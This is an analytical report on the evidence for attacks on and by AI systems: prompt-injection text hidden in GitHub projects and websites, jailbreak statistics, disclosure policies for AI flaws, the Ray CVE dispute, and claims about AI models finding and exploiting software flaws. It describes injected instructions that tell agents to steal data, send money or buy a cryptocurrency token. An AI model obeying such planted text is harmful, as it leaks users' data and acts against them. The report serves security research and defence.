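Even a carefully targeted attack may come from someone who intends no harm. Six of the 43 GitHub attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a test worked. Several of the targeted projects also had bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report flaws. Of the 35 attacks from accounts that still existed, only two came from accounts less than a month old, and the median account was 2.8 years old. Nakibly and Babo couldn't tell whether the attackers were researchers, bounty hunters or criminals with established accounts.

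The total of 43 potentially harmful attempts excludes 11 tests that were clearly labelled and could do no harm. It includes prompts that claimed to be tests but asked the agent to run commands, because a criminal can easily make the same claim. This rule makes sense for someone defending a project, since a stolen password is exposed whoever receives it. But the number of criminals behind the 43 attempts is unknown.

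In other cases, the attack's author is known but there is no sign of a victim. In one project's introductory file, the lead developer hid an encoded message telling AI systems to buy a cryptocurrency token. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack on visitors to the project, but they report no case of a visitor's AI system buying anything.

### Research methods and real attackers

Before AI agents became common, researchers were already asking what real attackers do. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues examined whether attackers compute gradients, the calculation behind many laboratory attacks on image classifiers. A 2023 review re-examined cases in MITRE ATLAS that had been described as real-world attacks, and another study surveyed 271 practitioners about the threat models used in research. These studies are useful history, but newer field data are a better guide to attacks on today's agents.

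Attackers appear to write mostly ordinary sentences. In Unit 42's data, social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, made up 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the prompts in their collection simply told the model to replace its current task.

This evidence is biased toward simple attacks, however, because a search for known phrases won't find attacks produced with gradients that look like meaningless strings of characters. Simple attacks are common among those that researchers can detect, but the data don't establish how many attackers use more technical methods.

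### The withdrawn claim about ransomware

A paper from MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, but it was withdrawn in 2025. The claim was about criminals using AI as a tool, not about attacks on AI systems, but both kinds of claim raise the problem of attribution, because someone has to connect a particular technique to a particular incident.

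The paper would have needed to define "used AI" to support the figure. The term could cover both an attacker who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note and one whose AI agent breaks into the network, though most readers would assume something closer to the second. The paper would also have needed a list of incidents and the criteria for selecting them, since attacks that interest AI researchers may not be typical.

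Each incident would then need its own evidence that the attacker used AI, such as records from an AI company, files from the attacker's computer, or malware that contacts a language model. A well-written phishing email wouldn't be enough, because people can write those without AI. Evidence that a criminal group had once used AI wouldn't be enough either, because the group may not have used it in its other attacks.

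Finally, the calculation would need a rule for incidents where nobody could tell. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 attacks and find enough evidence to decide in 200 of them, 160 of which used AI. That is 80% of the decided cases, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%:

> lowest possible share = 160 / 1,000 = 16%
>
> highest possible share = (160 + 800) / 1,000 = 96%

The undecided cases may also differ from the others, because an attacker's use of AI is easier to establish when the attacker was careless. The claim "80% of the cases in which we could tell" would be much weaker, but other researchers could check it against the list.

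### Why few reports may mean weak detection

The studies of websites and GitHub confirm no case in which an attacker's hidden text harmed a victim. Such cases may be rare, but they may also be hard to notice and trace. The number of public reports depends on several steps:

> reports = successful attacks × share noticed × share traced to the cause × share published

If 1,000 attacks succeed, victims notice 5% of them, investigators trace 20% of those to a prompt injection, and companies publish 30% of the traced cases, the public will see three reports. Ten successful attacks would produce about the same number if those rates were 70%, 70% and 60%. Nobody has measured these rates, so three reports could follow from 10 successful attacks or 1,000.

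A lack of public reports is strong evidence that no attack succeeded only if a successful attack would probably have been reported. If the chance of a report was 90%, the lack of one lowers the odds that an attack succeeded by 90%, but if the chance was 10%, it lowers them by only 10%.

The chance that a victim notices an attack depends on the kind of harm. The owner of a deleted database will notice, and so will someone whose assistant sends $5,000 to a stranger, which was the aim of one prompt in Unit 42's report. Stolen data is easier to miss because the original is still there and, as with EchoLeak, the assistant's answer may give no sign of the theft. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against destructive attacks than against theft, which was the most common goal of the GitHub attacks.

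The search methods miss attacks too. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed obvious noise, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Their own method doesn't rely on stock phrases, but it finds only hidden text, so it misses instructions written in plain view. It also misses any attack that the models wrongly discard before human review. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a website can show malicious text only to certain AI agents and harmless text to everyone else, including researchers' crawlers.

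Companies that run AI agents could learn more from their own records. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. They published the date and location of every attack, so project owners who kept their logs could check whether an agent read the text and what it did next. Owners could also plant a decoy password where only the agent can read it and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries to use it. An alarm would be strong evidence that data had leaked through the agent, even if the attacker's text had already disappeared.

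## Disclosure rules and which flaws become public

A company that finds an attack in its own logs, or a researcher who finds one in a test, must decide whom to tell and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, traces the practice back three decades in ordinary software. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must now have a policy for receiving such reports.

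Delaying disclosure gives users some protection while the vendor works on a fix. But each step in the disclosure process also removes or delays some true claims, so the public record isn't a representative sample of the flaws people have found.

### From private report to public record

Someone who finds a flaw first needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for a reporting channel at 264 companies that build AI products and found none at 96 (36%). Flaws in those companies' products may become public only if the finder publishes without warning the company. Fear of a lawsuit may also keep finders quiet. Safe harbour clauses, which offer people who report flaws some protection from legal action, appear in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

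The vendor then tries to confirm the claim. Its staff may fail to reproduce the attack, which is likely if it succeeds one time in twenty, or they may reproduce it and decide that the product is behaving as intended. In either case the vendor closes the report, and the public hears nothing unless the finder objects.

If the vendor accepts the claim, it starts on a fix. A flaw that is quick to repair can soon be published, while one that needs a redesign may wait for months. Vendors have little reason to announce a weakness they can't repair, and finders may also hold back because publishing would help attackers before users have a fix to install.

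During an embargo, the finder and the vendor keep the flaw secret. Finders often set a deadline so that the vendor can't delay forever. For example, the security firm Bishop Fox (2023) gave the makers of the Ray framework 90 days. Aim Security waited about five months before it published the EchoLeak flaw. Until the embargo ends, the flaw is missing from the public record, even if attackers have already found it.

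The flaw also needs an identifier, usually a CVE number. An organisation authorised by the CVE programme, which may be the vendor itself, assigns this number. Databases and scanning tools look up flaws by number, so they tend to miss those without one. After publication, the vendor can still dispute the entry, and the programme can withdraw it.

A flaw that gets through all these steps usually has an owner, a fix and an effect that the owner considers harmful. Piao and colleagues compared company policies with 320 public incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident database is also biased, because it relies on press coverage and public submissions. Even so, CVE counts for different types of attack partly reflect which types vendors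 agree to repair.

### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Vendors disagree about whether a model's behaviour can be a vulnerability. One view is that only the outcome matters, so if an email makes an assistant leak a customer's data, the company has a security flaw whether the cause is a database command or a prompt injection. The other view is that AI flaws need their own rules, because developers didn't write the faulty behaviour into the program and can't simply edit it out.

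Piao and colleagues drew their 264 companies from lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market research firm, and collected 168 disclosure documents. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The table counts how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types:

| Subject of the report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
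| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The study also reports these counts as percentages, which are easy to misread. Prompt injection was "in scope" in 71% of cases, but that is 10 of 14 mentions in a sample of 264 companies.

Most companies had taken no position on reports of AI flaws. The study classed 115 as silent, though some of these still repair AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study classed another 103 companies as restrictive, but 96 of these had no reporting channel and only seven refused AI reports outright. The remaining 46 had said which AI flaws they wanted reported or where to report them.

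Companies most often excluded a flaw because the reporter had shown no real security impact (eight companies) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies excluded results that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two excluded flaws they couldn't patch.

The leading developers' positions differed considerably when the study ended in August 2025:

- Google excluded jailbreaks from its security programme because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It had a separate channel for reports of abuse.
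- OpenAI held that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It took such reports through another channel, without payment.
- Meta excluded results that finders could not reproduce consistently.
- Anthropic asked for reports on any safety concern about its Claude models and had extended its bounty to the safeguards that jailbreaks try to defeat.
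- Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws. It defined one type, adversarial perturbation, as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected" output, which would seem to leave out an input that works only now and then.

The study found that 46 companies made 205 AI-related changes to these policies between 2018 and 2025, so any of these positions may have changed since. No company in the sample accepted reports of model extraction attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, although researchers had published the first such attack in 2016.

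Judging by outcome works well for prompt injection, where the victim is a user whose data or account the vendor already has to protect. Jailbreaks are harder to judge this way. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, and a company can reasonably say that a user who gets a rude poem out of a chatbot has harmed nobody. But Google's argument about the user's own session is weaker when the reply could help that user hurt someone else. Anthropic's bounty also shows that the technology doesn't force vendors to exclude jailbreaks.

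### Shared flaws and partial fixes

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder can identify who is responsible. An attack on a language model may work on models from ten developers and on thousands of products built on them. A finder who tells only one developer leaves users of the other models exposed once the attack becomes public, but telling every developer and product maker makes a leak more likely. Researchers who study AI products may not know which company's model a product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that the makers of such products either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose publicly whose model they use.

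A shared disclosure deadline is hard to meet. If each of ten developers independently has an 80% chance of finishing a fix within 90 days, the chance that all ten finish in time is only about 11%. When some miss the deadline, the finder has to either delay publication, which makes the users of the fastest developers wait, or publish while the slowest developers are still exposed. Developers who release their models' weights also can't replace the copies that others have already downloaded.

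*FLARE-AI* cites Vultron, a protocol that Householder published in 2022, as a formal model of how several vendors and coordinators can handle one flaw together. However, a protocol can't make vendors accept a report. Boucher and colleagues told several companies that attackers could use invisible changes to text against their commercial language systems. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher's team got little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time. Such experiences have led to calls for standard report forms, legal protection for testers and relays that pass reports along the supply chain.

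Even a willing developer may only be able to make the behaviour rarer. Suppose retraining cuts an attack's success rate from one try in five to one in a hundred. An attacker would then need 69 independent tries for an even chance of success, up from about three. That matters if each try costs money or might trigger an alarm, but it means little if the attacker can send a thousand emails unnoticed.

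CVE records have no good way to show that a flaw has become rarer but still exists. They list product versions as affected or unaffected, so the developer must either call the new model fixed, which isn't quite true, or leave the flaw open indefinitely. It would be more honest to report the success rate before and after the change, with the number of tries behind each figure. Some developers exclude such flaws from their programmes, and then no record shows that the flaw became rarer or that it ever existed.

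### The Ray dispute

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI computing work over a cluster of machines. For years, anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could submit a job and run their own code on the cluster without a password. This behaviour was catalogued as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, said it was not a vulnerability.

- **July 2022.** A researcher reported a related Ray flaw to Protect AI, a security company with its own bug bounty platform. The report stayed private for 16 months.
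- **28 August 2023.** Bishop Fox told Anyscale about three flaws, including the missing authentication. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, sent two reports of the same problem to Protect AI's platform at about the same time. The platform closed them because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended.
- **September 2023.** Attackers were already using the flaw, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Bishop Fox's embargo had more than two months to run.
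- **16 November 2023.** Protect AI published several Ray flaws. It also released a tool that ran code through the open control page, but it didn't list the missing authentication as a flaw.
- **28 November 2023.** MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the official record, appeared 92 days after Bishop Fox's report. It now has the tag "disputed".
- **30 November 2023.** In Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company said that it had fixed four of five reported problems and that the fifth, the missing authentication, was neither a vulnerability nor a bug.
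- **26 March 2024.** The security firm Oligo Security reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* gives the date.
- **November 2025.** Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign, in which different attackers hijacked clusters to mine cryptocurrency. By the end of the month, users of Ray 2.52.0 could switch on authentication.
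- **2026.** Version 2.59 turned authentication on by default for clusters on a user's own machine. Ray's documentation names version 2.61 as the release that extends this to all clusters.

Anyscale's reasoning was coherent. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so anyone allowed to reach the control page can already run code, and the lack of a password gives them no extra power. Anyscale put the security boundary outside the cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines away from it. It also worried that a built-in login would make users feel safe enough to neglect that isolation. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later.

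Bishop Fox assessed Ray in its default configuration, where a stranger with network access could take over every machine in a cluster and, in a typical cloud installation, might obtain powerful credentials for the owner's account. Users had downloaded one packaged version of Ray about five million times, and some were bound to leave the control page open to the internet. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, suggested that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the local network by default.

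The two sides agreed on what Ray did. Even Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". They disagreed about who should keep outsiders from reaching it, but a reader who sees "disputed" beside a CVE number could easily think someone doubts that the attack works.

According to Oligo Security, the label kept many development teams and most scanning tools from detecting the flaw. VentureBeat adds that researchers could not find it in Google's OSV vulnerability database, although it is now listed there as *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). This account is plausible, but it comes largely from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the label wasn't the only obstacle. Scanners also had no fixed version to recommend. The record lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the ones Bishop Fox wrote about, so a tool that compares version numbers could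 fail to flag a later release with the same behaviour. The record also puts the flaw in the wrong category, which may be because Bishop Fox's original advisory swapped the numbers of two flaws.

The evidence that exploitation occurred is stronger than the evidence of how many victims there were. Anyscale told TechTarget in 2024 that it had received no reports of exploitation. That doesn't contradict Oligo, because the owner of a hijacked server may not notice, or may see no reason to tell Anyscale. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand. That total isn't a count of victims, because it includes honeypots and the researchers confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

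Official records were slow to reflect this. Three days after Oligo's report, CISA assessed the state of exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), and MITRE's record still showed that value after an update in December 2025. In August 2026, CISA added a Ray flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*), but it was a different flaw, which affected versions before 2.52.0. CISA requires a clear remedy, which favours flaws like that one that users can fix by installing an update.

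The same argument came back when Ray added authentication but left it off by default. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, published an entry for that default in November 2025 and withdrew it within a week at MITRE's request. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. The entry also conflicted with the earlier one. OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory on the same default, still rated it critical, at 9.3, when last modified in February 2026.

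A vendor's security model is a good guide to whether its programmers made a mistake, but not to whether users need a warning, because that depends on how they set up the product. If the CVE programme had applied the rule from the second case to the first, the flaw exploited in two criminal campaigns would have had no CVE entry.

### Machine-generated reports

Vendors also turn reports away because they receive too many bad ones. Language models can now produce a convincing vulnerability report in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to show that it is wrong.

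The best-known case is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, which had run a bug bounty since April 2019. In January 2026 its creator, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would stop at the end of the month. In the announcement, which LWN's *Stenberg* excerpts, he blamed a stream of worthless submissions that took "a serious mental toll" and were sometimes slow to disprove. He had also come to feel that many reporters acted in bad faith, twisting whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and arguing for it at length, but rarely helping to improve curl.

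Stenberg did not reject all AI-assisted reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), a collection of extracts on the decision, notes that he knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections. Ending the payments removed the reward for submitting unchecked text, but the project still wanted real reports. In February it resumed receiving them through the platform HackerOne, according to CoClaw, an anonymous site and therefore a weak source. In May, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Maintainers who can run such a model themselves may have less use for strangers' unchecked output.

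Some bad reports contain no false statement about the code, which makes them harder to dismiss. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a 2026 essay by a developer who receives them, describes attacks that work only if something else has already gone wrong. In one example, an attacker can run code on a server by forging a signed cookie, but only after stealing the secret signing key. In another, the reporter crashed an internal function with bad input by calling it directly, which skipped the checks that normally protect it.

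The essay proposes asking for a working demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, which a maintainer can run without first having to find the error in a long argument. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 5 of 100 reports describe real flaws. If four of the people who sent those five can supply a demonstration, and five of the other 95 send one that looks good enough to need checking, the maintainer has nine reports to study instead of 100 but misses one real flaw.

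A rule that requires an attack the maintainer can reproduce is more likely to reject some kinds of true report than others. It rejects arguments based on a system's design, including the argument that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, until someone builds an attack. Attacks that work only occasionally may fail when the maintainer tries them. A finder may understand a flaw but lack the skill to exploit it, or be unable to complete the attack without breaking into someone else's system.

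Weaknesses that matter only after another failure are the hardest losses to judge. Signing keys do leak, for example, and a leak is much worse if the design lets someone with the key take full control of a server. The essay makes an exception for real bugs that greatly increase the damage from another common bug. It says developers should fix them, but that they usually need only a public bug report, without private disclosure or a CVE number. That is a sensible way to get the code fixed, but it leaves no record in the vulnerability databases.

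The essay also accepts, in place of a full demonstration, real examples of how the necessary conditions could arise, whether by accident or through an attacker's actions. Such examples would have helped in the Ray case. Bishop Fox had a working demonstration, but it didn't settle the dispute because Anyscale objected only to the assumption that a stranger could reach the control page. Researchers could have tested that assumption by counting the Ray servers open to the internet, which doesn't require breaking into any of them.

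## Publication norms, withheld details and incentives to overstate

Where a finder publishes affects how strongly they word a claim and how much evidence they release. Conference reviewers want something new, while companies want readers to buy their products or trust them. Researchers and companies also have good reasons to withhold some details, which makes it harder to distinguish an honest claim from an inflated one.

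### What conferences check

Researchers can publish a new attack, but they usually can't publish a successful reproduction of someone else's attack unless they add something, as Jailbreak Foundry did by turning its rebuilt attacks into a testing library. Researchers therefore have little career incentive to check published attacks, and some incentive to present a variation on an old attack as a new one. Security conferences have tried to make checking easier by asking authors for their artifacts.

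USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, made artifact sharing compulsory for 2026. Authors had to supply their artifacts with the submission or explain in an appendix why they couldn't, according to the call for papers in IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. They also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of the research. Authors may withhold an artifact for ethical reasons, for example if it is a zero-day exploit (an attack on a previously unknown flaw), but USENIX expects them to share everything else. The conference rejects papers that break the sharing rule, even those it has conditionally accepted, according to its *Ethics and open science policy*.

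The compulsory check covers only whether the artifacts are available. Under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, reviewers check whether the code works and gives the published results in a later, optional phase. An attack paper can therefore meet every requirement with code that no reviewer has run. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another of the four, offered all three checks in 2026 but only "strongly encouraged" authors to share their artifacts. Readers should look up which checks a particular paper passed, because they can't tell from the conference's name.

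The largest study of the problem predates these rules. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 papers on machine learning in security, published at the four conferences from 2013 to 2022. The work took more than eight person-years, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). The team could run 46% of the artifacts provided by authors, and only 20% of the code repositories it tested reproduced the published results. If both percentages have the same denominator, fewer than half of the artifacts that ran reproduced their paper's results.

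The other results may still be correct. Old code often fails because the libraries it needs have changed, and an author may have published an incomplete copy. But nobody could confirm those results by rerunning the code, which is a serious weakness in a field where researchers compare new results with earlier ones.

Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that artifact review has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet led other teams to reuse them. They propose "living artifacts", which run on public research infrastructure and which other teams can extend in numbered versions. This could let another team test an existing attack on a newer AI model without rebuilding the attack.

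Code that runs correctly can still test the wrong thing. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the same conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* reports that two of these pitfalls, sampling bias and an unsuitable threat model, affected 90% and 60% of the papers respectively. Most of the papers used machine learning to detect things such as malware, so the percentages may not hold for research on attacks against language models.

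### What companies gain from a report

Security firms publish attacks partly to sell protection against them. AI developers also publish the dangers of their own models, partly to show that they are careful. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the damage it might cause. The announcement was about attacks by an AI system rather than on one, but it raises the same questions about evidence.

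Such an announcement advertises both the company's caution and its product. Daniel Stenberg of curl called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in his post *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026). A marketing motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make it false.

Readers can do some of the checking with the report alone. The technical report on Mythos Preview, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gives several opportunities:

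- **Look for conditions far from the main figure.** The model produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier model had managed two in several hundred attempts. A footnote adds that the target was a test program without Firefox's sandbox or its other layers of defence. Elsewhere the report states that every exploit it discusses worked with all defences enabled, which can't be true of these.
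- **Look for failures.** Carlini and colleagues write that the model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that could allow attacks over a network but, after several thousand scans, exploited none of them remotely. An advertisement could easily have left this out, so its inclusion makes the successes more credible.
- **Ask who chose the examples.** The two long walkthroughs of Linux exploits are the ones that the team thought best demonstrated the model's abilities. They show what it can do at its best, not what it usually does.
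- **Ask whether the company sells the remedy.** The report advises defenders to start using AI models to find flaws. That may be good advice, but it also brings Anthropic customers. By August, a successor model was available in its Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Readers can also check whether a cheaper tool does as well. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview is unique. But the comparison is fair only if the smaller models had to search whole programs, because recognising a flaw is much easier for a model that has been pointed to the right file.

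### Whether to publish the details

The first argument for publishing everything is that other researchers can check the work. If a paper includes the exact prompts, code and logs, they can find out whether the attack works, whether the judge was too generous and whether a defence stops it. Defenders can also test their own systems, which they can't do with only a vague warning. And a rule that lets researchers withhold dangerous details also lets them hide weak work, because someone with a poor result can say that releasing the details would be irresponsible.

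The case for withholding details is that attackers can copy a working attack at once, while defenders need time to repair their systems. AI may be widening that gap. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, then wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts. The team says that turning a public patch into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks, and that the model did it faster and without help. If so, even publishing the patch helps attackers.

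The disagreement over publishing attack details depends largely on whether defenders can act on them. Publication helps users who install an available update or switch off the vulnerable feature. If neither is possible, attackers gain more. Prompt injection is difficult for both sides because it may never have a complete fix, and requiring researchers to wait for one could keep an attack secret forever.

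Withholding the details of an attack sometimes has little benefit. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that is a candidate in a NIST standards process. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million, while the two larger versions remained impractical to attack. Cryptographers can check this result themselves, and because HAWK isn't yet a standard, publication probably puts few users at risk.

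For flaws in products that people already use, there are several courses between full publication and silence:

- **Delayed release** works like the embargoes that vendors and finders agree on, but the authors should name a date. "When it is safe" commits them to nothing.
- **Vetted reviewers** can run an attack that the public never sees. This makes the result more trustworthy if the reviewers publish what they ran and how often it worked, but not if authors merely offer to share details on request, since readers can't tell whether anyone asked.
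- **Independent confirmation** lets an outside team report that the attack works without describing it. Its value depends on who selected and paid the team.

Selective access also gives power to whoever makes the selection. Schneier on Security criticises Anthropic for deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first. The criticism applies more to a tool that finds flaws in hospital software than to a paper shared with three reviewers, because hospitals outside the programme have to wait with their flaws unfixed.

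### What a cryptographic commitment proves

Another middle course is a cryptographic commitment, which lets an author fix a text now and reveal it later. The author runs the secret text through a hash function and publishes the output. Once the vendor has repaired the flaw, the author publishes the text, and anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the earlier output.

The April report used SHA-3-224, a hash function that produces 224 bits. Its security rests on two kinds of search being too long:

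> finding a text that matches a given fingerprint: about 2²²⁴ tries
>
> finding any two texts with the same fingerprint: about 2¹¹² tries

Preimage resistance stops readers from working backwards from a published hash to the secret text. It doesn't protect a text that is easy to guess, since anyone could hash each guess and compare the result with the published hash. Collision resistance stops a dishonest author from preparing two texts with the same hash and later revealing whichever suits them.

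A matching fingerprint proves only that the text existed by the time the fingerprint was published, not that the text is true, that the author wrote it, or that the flaw it describes is serious. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the committed files "could be empty". An author could also commit to a thousand guesses about flaws and reveal only the ten that turned out right.

The July 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* report lists 15 fingerprints of withheld documents, on subjects such as browser exploits and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. None of the 15 had been replaced in the July copy, which was consistent with the promise, but readers still had to take the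 documents' contents on trust.

Anthropic later built a public ledger, with 7,349 entries, that addresses some of these problems. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company never removes a fingerprint from the ledger, even when it withdraws a finding, so readers can count the findings it never reveals. Each committed document gives the exact version of the software and, where known, the steps to reproduce the flaw. For open-source software, a reader can install that version and try the steps.

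The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day anyone computed or published the fingerprint. To prove that a text existed by a given date, readers need a copy of the ledger that someone else saved by that date, such as a page in a web archive.

### What outsiders have confirmed about Mythos Preview

At the time of the April report, over 99% of the flaws that Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched. According to a summary at daily.dev, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity searched the CVE database and found about 40 records that might be linked to Anthropic. He could tie only one of them, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, directly to Project Glasswing. The low count was weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because most of the vulnerability reports were still private.

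The public record has grown since then. The table compares a copy of the dashboard Anthropic published in May with figures from Anthropic (2026) for November. Both cover flaws found by all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
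| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms reproduce each flaw before they confirm it, which makes the 94.2% fairly good evidence. But Anthropic engaged all six firms, so they wouldn't reach Srivastava's highest level of independence, which rules out commercial dependence on the outcome. Their count also includes bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix and duplicates of known flaws. The percentage doesn't apply to the 31,590 candidates they haven't reviewed, because the programme prioritises the most severe findings.

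Patches are better evidence, because a volunteer maintainer has little reason to repair a flaw that doesn't exist. The 629 patches cover 12% of the reported flaws. Most of the rest may still be real, since maintainers are slow and have received thousands of reports. But the outside firms did not check 3,225 of the reports before they went to maintainers.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable for critical flaws than for flaws overall. In April, the firms had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases, and Anthropic reasoned that, if this held, it would have more than a thousand further critical flaws. In November, overall agreement was similar, at 88% of 1,868 cases. But the model had rated 302 of those flaws as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%. They rated most of the others one step lower. The overall agreement is high mainly because of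 flaws rated "high", which are far more common. At the November rate, the firms would agree with about 560 of every thousand critical ratings the model gave.

Software maintainers provide some confirmation. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had identified, though Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* contrasts these bug reports with the "unwanted slop" that AI was producing a few months earlier.

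The model found one flaw in curl, which an anonymous summary of Stenberg's post, *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability* (2026), describes as low in severity. This is compatible with the Firefox result, since Firefox is a much larger program and curl's developers had already searched curl with other tools. Stenberg writes in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the security reports reaching curl had changed from AI slop to "high quality chaos" around March.

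Outsiders have confirmed that Claude models find real flaws in large numbers, but have confirmed much less about exploits. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks, though that is a different test from breaking into every major browser and operating system. The dashboard counts flaws, and a patched flaw doesn't show that the model could have turned it into a working attack.

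### GPT-4 and the 87% figure

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier example of how missing details affect a reported number. The paper reported that an agent built on GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of known flaws. (This is a different Fang from the one behind Jailbreak Foundry.) The agent could browse websites, search the web, run commands and write code, and it received the public description of each flaw.

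GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in the set. Even if the flaws were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. They weren't a random sample, because the team could use only open-source software in which it had managed to reproduce the flaw. Flaws that are easy for researchers to reproduce may also be easier for an agent to exploit.

The 87% also counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. The success rate for single attempts was 40%. If every flaw had the same 40% chance on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 92% of the time, which is reasonably close to 87%. Without the descriptions of the flaws, the agent identified five of the 15 but exploited only one of those, even with five attempts. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that GPT-4 could exploit a known flaw than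 that it could find a new one.

The comparison with other tools is weaker. Eight open models, GPT-3.5 and two vulnerability scanners all scored zero, but Fang, Bindu and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners can't exploit flaws autonomously and couldn't run on several of the targets.

The agent could also search the web, so it might have looked up answers online. Searching for a flaw's public description often turns up discussions of it, and sometimes a working exploit. The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it wasn't simply remembering those answers, but the paper reports no result with the search tool switched off. Transcripts would show which pages the agent read.

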